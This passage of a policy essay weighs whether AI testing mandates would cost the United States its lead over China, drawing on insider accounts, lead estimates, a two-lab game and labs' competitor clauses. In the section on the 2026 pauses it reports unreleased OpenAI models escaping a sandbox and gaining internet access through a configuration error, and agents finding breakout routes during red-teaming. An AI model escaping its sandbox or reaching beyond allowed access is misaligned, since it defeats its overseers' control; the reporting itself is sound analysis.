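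Outsiders can't tell who is right. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi is sceptical of the company but accepts that it may have legal or ethical reasons to keep the details private. He also quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so, which is some evidence that the company had tolerated open criticism.

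Either account of the firings would discourage other people from speaking. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Wang told the remaining staff they "could be next" if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups. If she is right, employees will keep their objections to themselves. If OpenAI is right, employees have learned that it strictly enforces its rules on sensitive information, which surely cover a memo explaining why executives chose a release date. In both cases, reporters will hear mostly from people who have left, feel strongly, or will take a risk that most colleagues won't.

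The dismissals can't have influenced accounts that reporters published in 2024 and 2025, but staff may have had earlier ones in mind. OpenAI reportedly fired two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks, a month before it launched GPT-4o.

It is harder to say which way this skews the answers about China. The people who speak are often safety researchers, who may be quick to suspect commercial motives and seldom attend meetings about foreign competition. Staff who deal with Washington probably think about China more, but few of them complain to reporters about short tests. On the other hand, a tester who heard a manager use China to dismiss a safety concern would have good reason to report it. Not all of OpenAI's safety-minded critics play down China, either. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on its long-term safety team, later wrote an essay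 arguing that "the free world's very survival is at stake" in the contest with the Chinese Communist Party.

### What one account is worth

A single insider's account can be weak evidence of what drove a release decision. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that when domestic pressure dominates, insiders who speak about the decision name a domestic cause 90 per cent of the time. Suppose that when Chinese pressure dominates, they still name a domestic cause 60 per cent of the time, because they see only the nearest deadline and reporters ask them about Google. They are then 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 times as likely to name a domestic cause under domestic pressure as under Chinese pressure. After one such account, someone who started at even odds should put the odds that domestic pressure dominated at only 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent.

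An insider who blamed China would be much more informative than one who blamed a domestic cause. If every account that doesn't name a domestic cause names China, then insiders blame China 40 per cent of the time under Chinese pressure and 10 per cent of the time under domestic pressure, a ratio of 4 to 1. Under these assumptions, one tester blaming DeepSeek would slightly outweigh three independent testers blaming Google, whose combined ratio is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1.

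The accounts may not be independent of each other. Two people on the GPT-4o testing team may have heard the same explanation at the same meeting, in which case the second account adds almost nothing and the ratio stays near 1.5. Accounts of different launches are better, but the five OpenAI cases share a company, and a single Fortune article supplies the causes for two of them. If we count investors and the product calendar as domestic causes, five fully independent cases would give about 7.6 to 1. On these made-up numbers, the right figure is between 1.5 and 7.6.

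The result depends heavily on the 60 per cent figure. If insiders could usually recognise Chinese pressure, and named a domestic cause only 20 per cent of the time when Chinese pressure dominated, one account would favour domestic pressure by 4.5 to 1. If they nearly always missed Chinese pressure and the figure were 85 per cent, the account would be almost no evidence either way. Learning how much testers know about how release dates are chosen would therefore be more useful than collecting another complaint from the same team.

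### Evidence that would decide more

Internal memos would help most, particularly those that executives wrote before a launch and did not expect outsiders to read. A memo in which an executive moved a launch to an earlier date because of DeepSeek would be strong evidence of Chinese pressure. A long series of release plans that mentioned Google, Anthropic and investors but never China would count heavily against the idea that executives privately see the two races as linked. Emails from the same weeks would show whether testers had not heard the wider reasons. A court or a congressional committee could demand such papers from several labs, which would also reduce the dependence on OpenAI.

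Researchers could run a weaker test with public information. They could list each lab's launches over several years and count how many came within a few days of an American rival's launch and how many within a few days of a Chinese rival's. They would then need to compare both counts with what chance would produce, because companies release models so often that many launches will coincide by accident. They could also look for launches just before scheduled events, such as Google's conference, and just after unexpected ones, which a lab could not plan to pre-empt.

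Release dates alone can't show that anyone shortened a test. But labs know when testers received each model and how many days of testing they had originally planned, and labs could publish both without revealing anything about how their models work.

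## The argument that testing mandates would cost the United States its lead over China

Altman told Senator Cruz that prior approval would be disastrous, and OpenAI warned California that SB 1047 could damage American competitiveness. Neither explained step by step how a legal duty to test would hand the race to China. Spelled out in full, the race-based argument has four premises:

1. A testing mandate delays American releases.
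2. The delay shortens the American lead over China.
3. A shorter lead does serious harm.
4. No design of mandate avoids this.

The conclusion is that legislators should reject testing mandates.

The conclusion also requires the harm to be greater than whatever harm the tests would prevent. A supporter could reply that an authoritarian government in control of the most powerful AI would be worse than almost anything a test might catch. That may be right, but then a great deal depends on how much of the lead a mandate would take away. The four premises as worded don't distinguish a mandate that shortens a seven-month lead by three weeks from one that eliminates it.

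### Whether a mandate delays releases

The best support for the first premise is how little time labs have sometimes given their testers. If OpenAI spent nine days testing GPT-4o, a 30-day minimum would have delayed the model by three weeks, however efficiently the company worked. Requiring a regulator's approval before release could take even longer. People would blame a regulator who approved a dangerous model, but hardly anyone would notice if a good model came out two months late, so the regulator has little reason to hurry.

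Many proposed rules would take far less time than that. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists the main ones: the biggest companies would have to publish a safety policy and the document that sets out what their models may do, and they could not retaliate against whistleblowers. They would also have to test whether their models can hack critical infrastructure or help make biological weapons, and tell the government about any that can. The post calls these "relatively cheap asks". Labs already run such tests, so a law that required them without setting how long they must last would rarely delay a release.

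Opponents of testing mandates can reply that mild rules become stricter in practice. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes how the White House reacted to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with alarming hacking abilities, by creating a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime for frontier models". The text of the president's June 2026 order makes it voluntary and rules out licensing. If the description is fair, legislators can't reliably judge how much delay a rule will cause from its text, and they should worry about how officials will apply even a modest law. But the example also shows that officials can delay a release without a testing mandate, so rejecting mandates wouldn't remove the risk.

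The premise therefore holds for rules that require prior approval, or a minimum testing period longer than a lab's own tests would take, but it is mostly false for rules that require published plans and yearly audits.

### How far ahead the released American models are

A lead given in months usually measures how long ago the best American model scored what the best Chinese model scores now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to match today's best American model. Legislators would probably rather know the forward-looking gap, but estimating it requires forecasts about chips, talent and much else, so nearly all published figures are backward-looking.

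Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is generous to open models, because one counts as having caught up if it scores higher in just 5 per cent of resampled sets of benchmark results. When the researchers required a higher score outright, the lag was six months.

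Those four months measure the lag of open models, which is different from China's lag because some American models are open, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155 on the index in April 2026, when the strongest open Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, scored 152. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the open-model lag would have shrunk at once, although no Chinese lab had improved. If Chinese labs started keeping their best models closed, the open-model lag would overstate how far behind they were.

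Epoch AI puts the average lag of Chinese models since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. The strongest Chinese models in its May data were open, so the difference between four months and seven probably comes mostly from the longer period and perhaps from a stricter comparison.

In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published test results for Chinese models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covered only hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older,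 and DeepSeek's model did worse. AISI had found open models six to ten months behind the frontier through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. It warned that the result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring.

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, examined the same model that month. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, and about as good at hacking as a model from February. Earlier in the year, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The most recent such measurement is from 16 October, when Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported on Z.ai's next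 model, GLM-5.3.

| Source | Models compared with the best American or closed ones | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models from any country | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese models | The same index | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests of April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | About 8 months |
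| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability, then hacking | About 6 months, then about 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

Some observers think the United States has lost its lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026, beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one set of tests of front-end coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But a joint assessment by the British and American testing bodies, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found K3 well below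 the latest models at hacking. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that K3 was at least four months behind and guessed that the gap was six.

News reports also give the gap as a percentage of test scores. Bloomberg Intelligence found a record low of 6 per cent in the summer, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, put it at around 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Nobody can convert these percentages into months, and they depend heavily on the choice of tests. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, against 100 for GPT-5.5, but only 42 against 78 on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language.

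Six or seven months seems a fair central estimate of the US lead over China in released models at the end of 2026. The lead may be growing. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* on 27 November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

### The lead in development

All these figures compare models that the public or outside testers can use. Labs also have unreleased models, and a testing mandate affects a lead in those differently from a lead in released ones. If a lab finishes a model in January and the law delays its release until March, customers wait two months for it, but the lab's own engineers can use it from January to build the next one.

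The American lead in development is probably larger than the lead in released models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models inside the company for months, while Chinese labs seem to rush theirs out, and adds about two months to the lead to account for this. That figure is the author's own estimate and is hard to check. China's limited supply of chips is a stronger reason to expect the development lead to last. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that export controls and limited capital had left Chinese labs short of computing power, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects China's main domestic chipmaker to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028.

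ChinaTalk goes further and argues that holding models back may protect the lead. Chinese labs learn from American releases, partly through distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. The article relies on an estimate by IFP, a think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months, leaving roughly the lead that Epoch AI measures. If American labs held each model back for six more months, Chinese labs would have to wait six more months to copy it, so the gap might not change much.

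This is a good objection to the second premise, but ChinaTalk admits that the evidence behind the estimate is scarce. American customers would also notice the first delay immediately, while Chinese labs could still learn from earlier American models and would slow down only later. The lead in released models would therefore shrink for a while before it recovered. Delay also doesn't prevent the theft of secrets or stop researchers at different labs from sharing ideas in conversation. And the labs may be ending distillation by other means. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold, a delay would protect less, but the lead should grow anyway.

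Someone who accepts the second premise can still argue that a lab's development depends on its releases. Sales pay for chips, users find faults, and engineers answering a regulator's questions aren't building the next model.

### What 21 days would cost

The calculation below assumes an American lead of four months, or about 122 days, which is at the low end of the estimates and so favours the race-based argument. It also assumes that Chinese labs keep their pace whatever American labs do, which ignores ChinaTalk's point about copying. If a law required 30 days of testing, a lab that tests each model for nine days, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4o, would release each model 21 days later, losing about 17 per cent of the lead. If the law required 180 days, each release would come 171 days later, which is longer than the whole lead, and Chinese companies would have the better released model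 for the last 49 days of the wait.

These delays don't add up if the lab keeps developing during the test. Each later model is ready when it would have been anyway, waits its own 21 days, and comes out 21 days late. The lead in released models falls once, from 122 days to 101, and stays there.

But if the lab can't start on a new generation until it has released the previous one, the second model starts 21 days late and is delayed another 21, so it comes out 42 days late. After five rounds the lab has lost 105 days, or 86 per cent of the lead, in development as well as in released models.

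| Change | Days lost | Share of a four-month lead (122 days) | Share of a seven-month lead (213 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests go from 9 days to 30, while development continues | 21 | 17% | 10% |
| Tests go from 9 days to 180, while development continues | 171 | 140% | 80% |
| Five rounds of 21 extra days, each holding up the next model | 105 | 86% | 49% |

Most labs are closer to the case where development continues, since they train new models while customers use the old ones. They would be likely to halt development completely during a test only if a law barred them from training on, or even using, an untested model internally. Some waiting is plausible, though, if the same specialists test one model and help to build the next. If 20 per cent of each delay carried over, the fifth model would be about 38 days late (21 days for its own test and roughly 17 from the four before it), or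 31 per cent of the four-month lead.

A company can also go through five rounds in under nine months. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and versions 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 by late April 2026, not counting smaller or specialised models. A law that required the full testing period for each of these models would impose far more waiting than one that required it only after a large jump in ability.

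### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 for safety reasons, which is the closest thing to an experiment on the effects of delay. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which engineers run it. OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a stage in which engineers reward a model for successful attempts. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

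In September, a research model then used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments, and the agents found weaknesses that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that many websites depend on, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

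Anthropic gave less detail. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It has also said it delayed the first stage of training on a recent model to improve security, but did not say for how long.

Nobody appears to have measured how any of these pauses affected the lead, and the usual measures are too imprecise to show it. In the spring of 2026, the best open and closed models were eight points apart on Epoch AI's index, or four to six months. At that rate, 11 days corresponds to between half and three-quarters of a point. Epoch AI's margin of error for the eight-point gap ran from seven to 11 points, so an effect that small would not be detectable.

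Estimates made after the September pause began indicate that the US lead did not collapse. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for hacking in October, and Ahmed warned of a gap of up to nine months. Ahmed's article attributes China's difficulties to export controls, immature chips and a crackdown on distillation, any of which could have hidden a small loss from the pauses. The evidence is therefore good against the claim that a two-week delay would be ruinous, but nearly useless for judging whether such a delay shortens the lead by two weeks, a few days or not at all.

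The pauses were in one way harsher than a testing mandate, because they stopped training and internal use and so directly reduced the development lead. But they were also easier to bear, because each company chose when to stop and what to keep running, and could start again without permission. OpenAI's decision in September to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra from customers is closer to a mandate. Its effect on the lead depends on what the company does with the model internally, which outsiders can't see.

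### Why a shorter lead might do harm

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and so "every month counts". The reasoning is clearest in a post by Anthropic that describes two possible versions of 2028, by which time the company expects AI systems that could transform the world. In one of them, the United States has kept its advantage in computing power by tightening export controls and stopping distillation. If a few years decide which governments set the terms for such a technology, a lead lost during those years could be lost permanently, and caution now would do little harm only if the lead could be rebuilt in time.

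There is also a safety argument for keeping the lead. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Current Chinese models have fairly weak safeguards. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and the model refused none. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

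The main objection is that a short testing delay would shrink the US lead without ending it. The worst harm happens if China moves ahead, and a delay causes that only when it is longer than the lead at the time. The smallest gap that Epoch AI has recorded since 2023 is four months. Three extra weeks of testing would not have put a Chinese model in front at any point since then, but 171 extra days would have done so when the gap was narrowest. The past may be a poor guide, since AI systems that speed up AI research could make a week's delay matter more than a month's does now. But that would also make it more dangerous to release an untested system.

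A lead is valuable partly because it allows time for caution. If the point of being six months ahead is to have time to prepare, then 30 days of testing is one way to use that time. Testing needn't disadvantage defenders either, because a lab could give hospitals, banks and software makers early access during the test period so they could start preparing before the public release.

Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) disputes the idea of a single lead. It says the United States is ahead in large models and software tools, while China is ahead in physical AI, such as robots. Delaying a chatbot by a few weeks would have little effect on China's position in robotics. This weakens the talk of winning and losing, but a government that worries about hacking still has good reason to care about the lead in language models.

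### Whether early adoption is hard to reverse

Smith's argument to the Senate about worldwide adoption depends only on customers being hard to win back, not on a decisive moment in 2028. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, shared his worry about arriving late. She warned at the start of the hearing of "another Huawei" if the country didn't move fast, according to Lima-Strong's transcript.

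Huawei's networks are hard to replace because a phone company has to send engineers up its masts. A language model is usually easier to replace. Many businesses use one over the internet, and a programmer can switch their software to a competitor's model in an afternoon, though checking that everything still works takes longer. Switching is harder for an organisation that has retrained a model on its own records, written its procedures around the model, or signed a long contract.

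Where switching is hard, American companies' existing customers are also less likely to leave. ChatGPT's weekly users number more than twice the monthly users of ByteDance's chatbot, the Chinese product that 80,000 Hours compares it with. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. If customers rarely switch, most of these people will still be there after a three-week delay, and if they switch easily, an American lab can win them back with its next model. The delay puts at risk the customers who make a first, lasting choice during those weeks, and there can't be many of them in a typical three-week period.

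Customers who choose Chinese models often have reasons unrelated to release dates. They can download the weights, run them on their own computers and keep their data at home, and they pay less. According to Axios, Kimi K3 cost 40 per cent less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and beat it in one popular ranking. In AISI's tests, a full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model. A ministry that picks DeepSeek at that price would probably make the same choice if an American model came out three weeks earlier.

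The adoption argument is stronger for long delays, and it has grown stronger since 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. A customer facing a six-month wait would now have a much cheaper alternative that had nearly caught up. ChinaTalk doubts that the lost sales would all go to China, and some customers would surely make do with the previous American model. But six months is long enough to train staff and build products around a competitor, so Smith's warning deserves to be taken seriously for delays of that length.

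Altman told the senators that he wanted the whole world to use American chips, models and applications together. Countries make lasting decisions about data centres, which are much more like Huawei's networks than a chatbot subscription is. But those decisions depend on export rules, loans and electricity, and testing one model for three more weeks would hardly affect them.

### Whether every design costs time

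The fourth premise is false as stated, since a law can require a published plan or a yearly audit without delaying any model. Supporters of the premise could make a much better argument, that a rule can't give hurried testers more time without delaying something. This explains why SB 53 can place little burden on labs and still leave them free to test for only a week.

But extra testing time need not delay a release by the same amount, because testers can start on a checkpoint. If 20 of 30 required days overlapped with work the lab had to do anyway, the release would wait only ten days, about as long as the nine GPT-4o waited. A law would have to specify how large a late change to the model must be to restart the testing period, and labs would have an incentive to call every change small.

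Legislators could also limit the delay directly. They could require the full period only for a large jump in ability and a few days for an update. If the law required prior approval, they could let a company release its model when the regulator hasn't answered within 30 days, so that a slow regulator couldn't stretch a one-month review to six. Opponents may reasonably doubt that these limits would survive the first serious accident, which would create pressure to lengthen every deadline. Companies would press just as hard to shorten the deadlines if there were no accident, though.

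A testing mandate can also be unfair if it delays only some companies. The White House's voluntary reviews cover certain closed models but reportedly not open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Since most leading American models are closed and most leading Chinese ones are open, a mandate with the same gap would delay American companies but not their Chinese competitors. Congress could instead require the same test for every model that a company sells or hosts in the United States, wherever its developers are. Chinese models would then also be delayed in reaching American business customers. People could still download the weights privately, however. The rule also would not bind a Chinese company selling in Brazil or Indonesia, so an American lab that chose to delay its launch worldwide would still reach those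 markets later.

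## What changes in that argument if domestic rivals cause the hurry

Suppose that American rivals and the companies' own product schedules explain every rushed safety test, at OpenAI and the other frontier labs. The published accounts can't establish this, because nearly all of them concern OpenAI. But the assumption shows which parts of the race-based argument depend on the cause of the hurry.

### Motives and truth

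Imagine two bakeries on the same street that open at five in the morning because each is afraid of losing customers to the other. When the town council considers a law against opening before seven, the bakers warn that their customers will go to a supermarket outside town. The supermarket never influenced their opening hours, and the bakers obviously want to stop the law, but their warning may still be right. Whether customers would drive to the supermarket depends on its distance and prices, not on the bakers' motives.

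Executives who warn lawmakers about China are in much the same position. The race-based argument is about what would happen after a law passed, so its premises could all be true even if no lab had ever shortened a test because of China. Perhaps Chinese companies seldom affect American release dates because American labs launch quickly enough to stay ahead. If a law delayed American models by six months, product managers who now watch Google might have to start watching DeepSeek.

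A speaker's motive matters when listeners have to take his word. If an executive gives figures for a delay and a lead, senators can check them. Altman gave no figures when he called prior approval disastrous, so the senators had only his judgement. A company that wanted to avoid a rule might say the same thing whether or not it was true, so his answer is weak evidence. It isn't evidence for the opposite view, though, and estimating the harm from a delay still requires comparing the extra testing days with the size of the American lead.

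If American rivals cause the hurry, the executives' testimony is much weaker evidence on the narrower question of why labs test quickly. Someone listening to the hearings could easily conclude that they do so because China is close behind, which would be wrong. It would also be wrong to hope that labs would give their testers more time once the Chinese threat receded, because they would still be competing with each other.

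### A game with two labs

A simple game shows why this matters for a law. Two American labs, Alder and Birch, are each about to release a model and can either test it fully or cut the tests short. The numbers are invented, and a higher number means a better result for that company. They leave out foreign competitors for now.

| | Birch tests fully | Birch cuts its tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder tests fully** | Alder 3, Birch 3 | Alder 1, Birch 4 |
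| **Alder cuts its tests** | Alder 4, Birch 1 | Alder 2, Birch 2 |

If Birch tests fully, Alder gets 4 by cutting its tests and 3 by testing fully. If Birch cuts its tests, Alder gets 2 by cutting and 1 by testing fully. Alder therefore does better by cutting whatever Birch does, and the same is true of Birch. So both cut and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both tested fully. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither company is reckless or dishonest.

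If a law makes both labs test fully, each gets 3 − *c*, where *c* is what it loses to foreign competitors that the law doesn't bind. That is better than the 2 each gets when both hurry, as long as *c* is below 1. If *c* is 0.3, each gets 2.7 and should favor the law. If *c* is 1.5, each gets 1.5 and would rather keep hurrying. In that case the labs weren't trapped to begin with, because even a voluntary agreement to test fully would have left them worse off.

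Labs also need a reason to obey the law. A lab that secretly cuts its tests gains 1, whatever the other lab does, and avoids losing *c* to foreign competitors, so the expected penalty must be greater than 1 + *c*. New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation is surely too small to deter a company with billions in revenue if the company faces no other consequences.

Insider accounts are evidence about the numbers in the table. A source's claim that OpenAI chose a launch date to draw attention away from Google suggests that a lab gains by launching ahead of an American rival, or loses by launching behind one. It provides almost no evidence about *c*, because no insider has seen what happens when every American lab waits and a Chinese lab doesn't. More accounts of rushing because of Google would strengthen the case that a law could do something no lab can do alone, but legislators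 would still have to find out what would be lost by passing it.

The parameter *c* measures what the companies lose, mostly in sales, while the race-based argument is about national power. A government might reasonably accept a *c* of 1.5 if the tests were likely to prevent a disaster, since the table leaves out everyone who doesn't own or work for a lab. It might also reject a *c* of 0.3 if even a small loss of sales gave China a dangerous advantage. Legislators can use the game to judge whether labs should welcome a mandate, but not to decide whether to pass one.

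By late 2026 OpenAI was describing its position in much the same way. In OpenAI's 30 November post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that shared standards would allow progress "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage". They said OpenAI had paused work in September "at a real competitive cost", and that it often made safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. They also distinguished commercial from national competition, which Altman had not done for the Senate.

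OpenAI's earlier behaviour doesn't fit the game so well. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, which would have bound its largest American competitors too. A lab stuck in the table's bad outcome should have been interested in that bill. Perhaps OpenAI thought *c* was high, disliked the bill for other reasons, or expected to do better than its rivals if they all hurried. The game may also describe the industry less well than its executives now suggest.

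### What the safety policies say about competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written clauses on how a competitor's conduct could change their own precautions. These clauses are useful evidence because the companies wrote them to govern their own decisions rather than to argue against a bill.

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers the possibility that "another frontier AI model developer" will develop or release a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own required safeguards in that area. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", which it says is to avoid a race to the bottom.

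The clause does not distinguish between domestic and foreign competitors. A Chinese model with weak safeguards would count as much as an American one, provided it had reached the same level of danger. The shorter public wording in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* refers to "another frontier AI developer" and also does not mention a country.

The clause is about safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and it doesn't let OpenAI shorten a test because a rival has done so. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI wrote that it could now release better models "more often than ever" and needed tests suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment". Every model the framework covers therefore goes through automated tests, while slower studies with human experts happen periodically or when the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. OpenAI published the framework four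 days after the Financial Times reported on the hurried testing of o3. It attributed the faster releases to technical progress and not to a rival, but in effect it was fitting its tests to its release schedule.

Anthropic's policy goes further, because it covers delay as well as safeguards. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". In it, Anthropic promises to delay developing and releasing a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise applies if Anthropic has built or is about to build such a model and has clear evidence that "no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic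 has strong evidence that "all competitors" with such models can make a strong argument for their safety, it promises to match them, and to delay if it can't.

Anthropic does not define "competitor" by country either, and its promise to match competitors' strong precautions applies only if "all" of them take such precautions. If every American lab did so under a new law but one Chinese lab with a highly capable model did not, Anthropic would not have to keep the promise. This gives some support to executives who say that foreign labs matter. It also means that Congress could not make the promise binding simply by regulating American companies, though it could impose the duty directly.

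In the introduction to the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused and others carried on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This resembles the two-lab game with more players. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, so the passage is not evidence that rivals had already caused any lab to cut its tests. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic does consider other countries, recommending that governments harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

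In a post about the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also wrote that governments had come to put AI competitiveness and economic growth first, and it listed "an anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons for making more modest promises. This is awkward for the race-based argument, because if warnings about China help persuade legislators against laws that bind all the labs, they also give each lab a better reason to loosen its own rules. It would be unfair to attribute the political climate to one company's testimony, however, since the government had its own reasons for favouring growth.

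The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the same three commitments but adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases those commitments don't cover. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the April 2025 clause may be removed.

These clauses could also weaken California's law, which requires labs to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a lab put a competitor clause in that framework, it could relax its safeguards after a rival's release and still comply. OpenAI has published a separate document for its legal obligations, which applies only the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework. To close this gap, a legislature could forbid such clauses in the binding document, or allow them only for competitors the law doesn't cover.

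### Rivalry as the source of the lead

Some people will object that rivalry among American labs keeps the country ahead, so a law that softens that rivalry would help China. OpenAI makes part of this argument in its November post, where it credits commercial competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

A testing rule would only stop labs from overtaking rivals by skipping tests. Labs would still compete on research, price and quality. They would also still compete to finish first, because under a minimum testing period, a lab that gives its model to testers sooner can launch sooner. Coordination within the industry, which Amodei called for in September, might reduce rivalry more than a law would, because companies that discuss how fast to go may stop trying so hard to beat each other.

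The objection is stronger against long testing periods, which might lead a lab that relies on its releases for income and feedback to do less of the research that rivalry is supposed to encourage.

### Hurry that has nothing to do with a rival

The two-lab game fits Google's conference better than it fits o1, if it is true that Altman hurried the model out to impress investors. A company that needs money this month, or has promised its staff a launch on the 13th, may hurry even without a competitor.

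Suppose instead that each lab gets 4 by cutting its tests and 3 by testing fully, whatever the other one does. Both cut their tests and get 4, so neither is trapped by the other's choice. A mandate leaves each with 3 − *c*, which is a loss even if *c* is zero, so we should expect both to oppose it. The argument that the law protects companies from each other therefore fails here. The ordinary argument for safety rules still applies, because people outside the company may get hurt and had no say in the launch date.

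That argument can be good enough, since a city can justify inspecting restaurant kitchens even if the restaurants aren't in a prisoner's dilemma. But it requires evidence that short tests miss real dangers, whereas in the original game the labs themselves would prefer to test for longer.

This kind of hurry may also be the easiest to prevent. A company that knows it needs 30 days of testing can schedule them before it sets a launch date. If it needs to impress investors, it can show them the model privately while the testers finish. Even if a funding round is partly a form of rivalry, investors can compare the model with others before the public has it.

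### Whether pledges would be enough

If labs would all prefer to test fully, they could promise each other to do it, but the promise would be hard to enforce. People often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when they face each other repeatedly and can punish anyone who cheats. AI labs do face each other repeatedly, but they can't see how long their rivals test, so they can't tell who cheated.

Pledges about testing time have a poor record. On 21 May 2024, eight days after launching GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that it needed to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches". The complaints about o3 came less than a year later. OpenAI had made GPT-4o under the 2023 White House pledge. According to the Sun Journal, the company told the Washington Post that it had run extensive tests and held back some multimedia features to comply. It may well have complied, since the pledge didn't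 specify how long testing should take.

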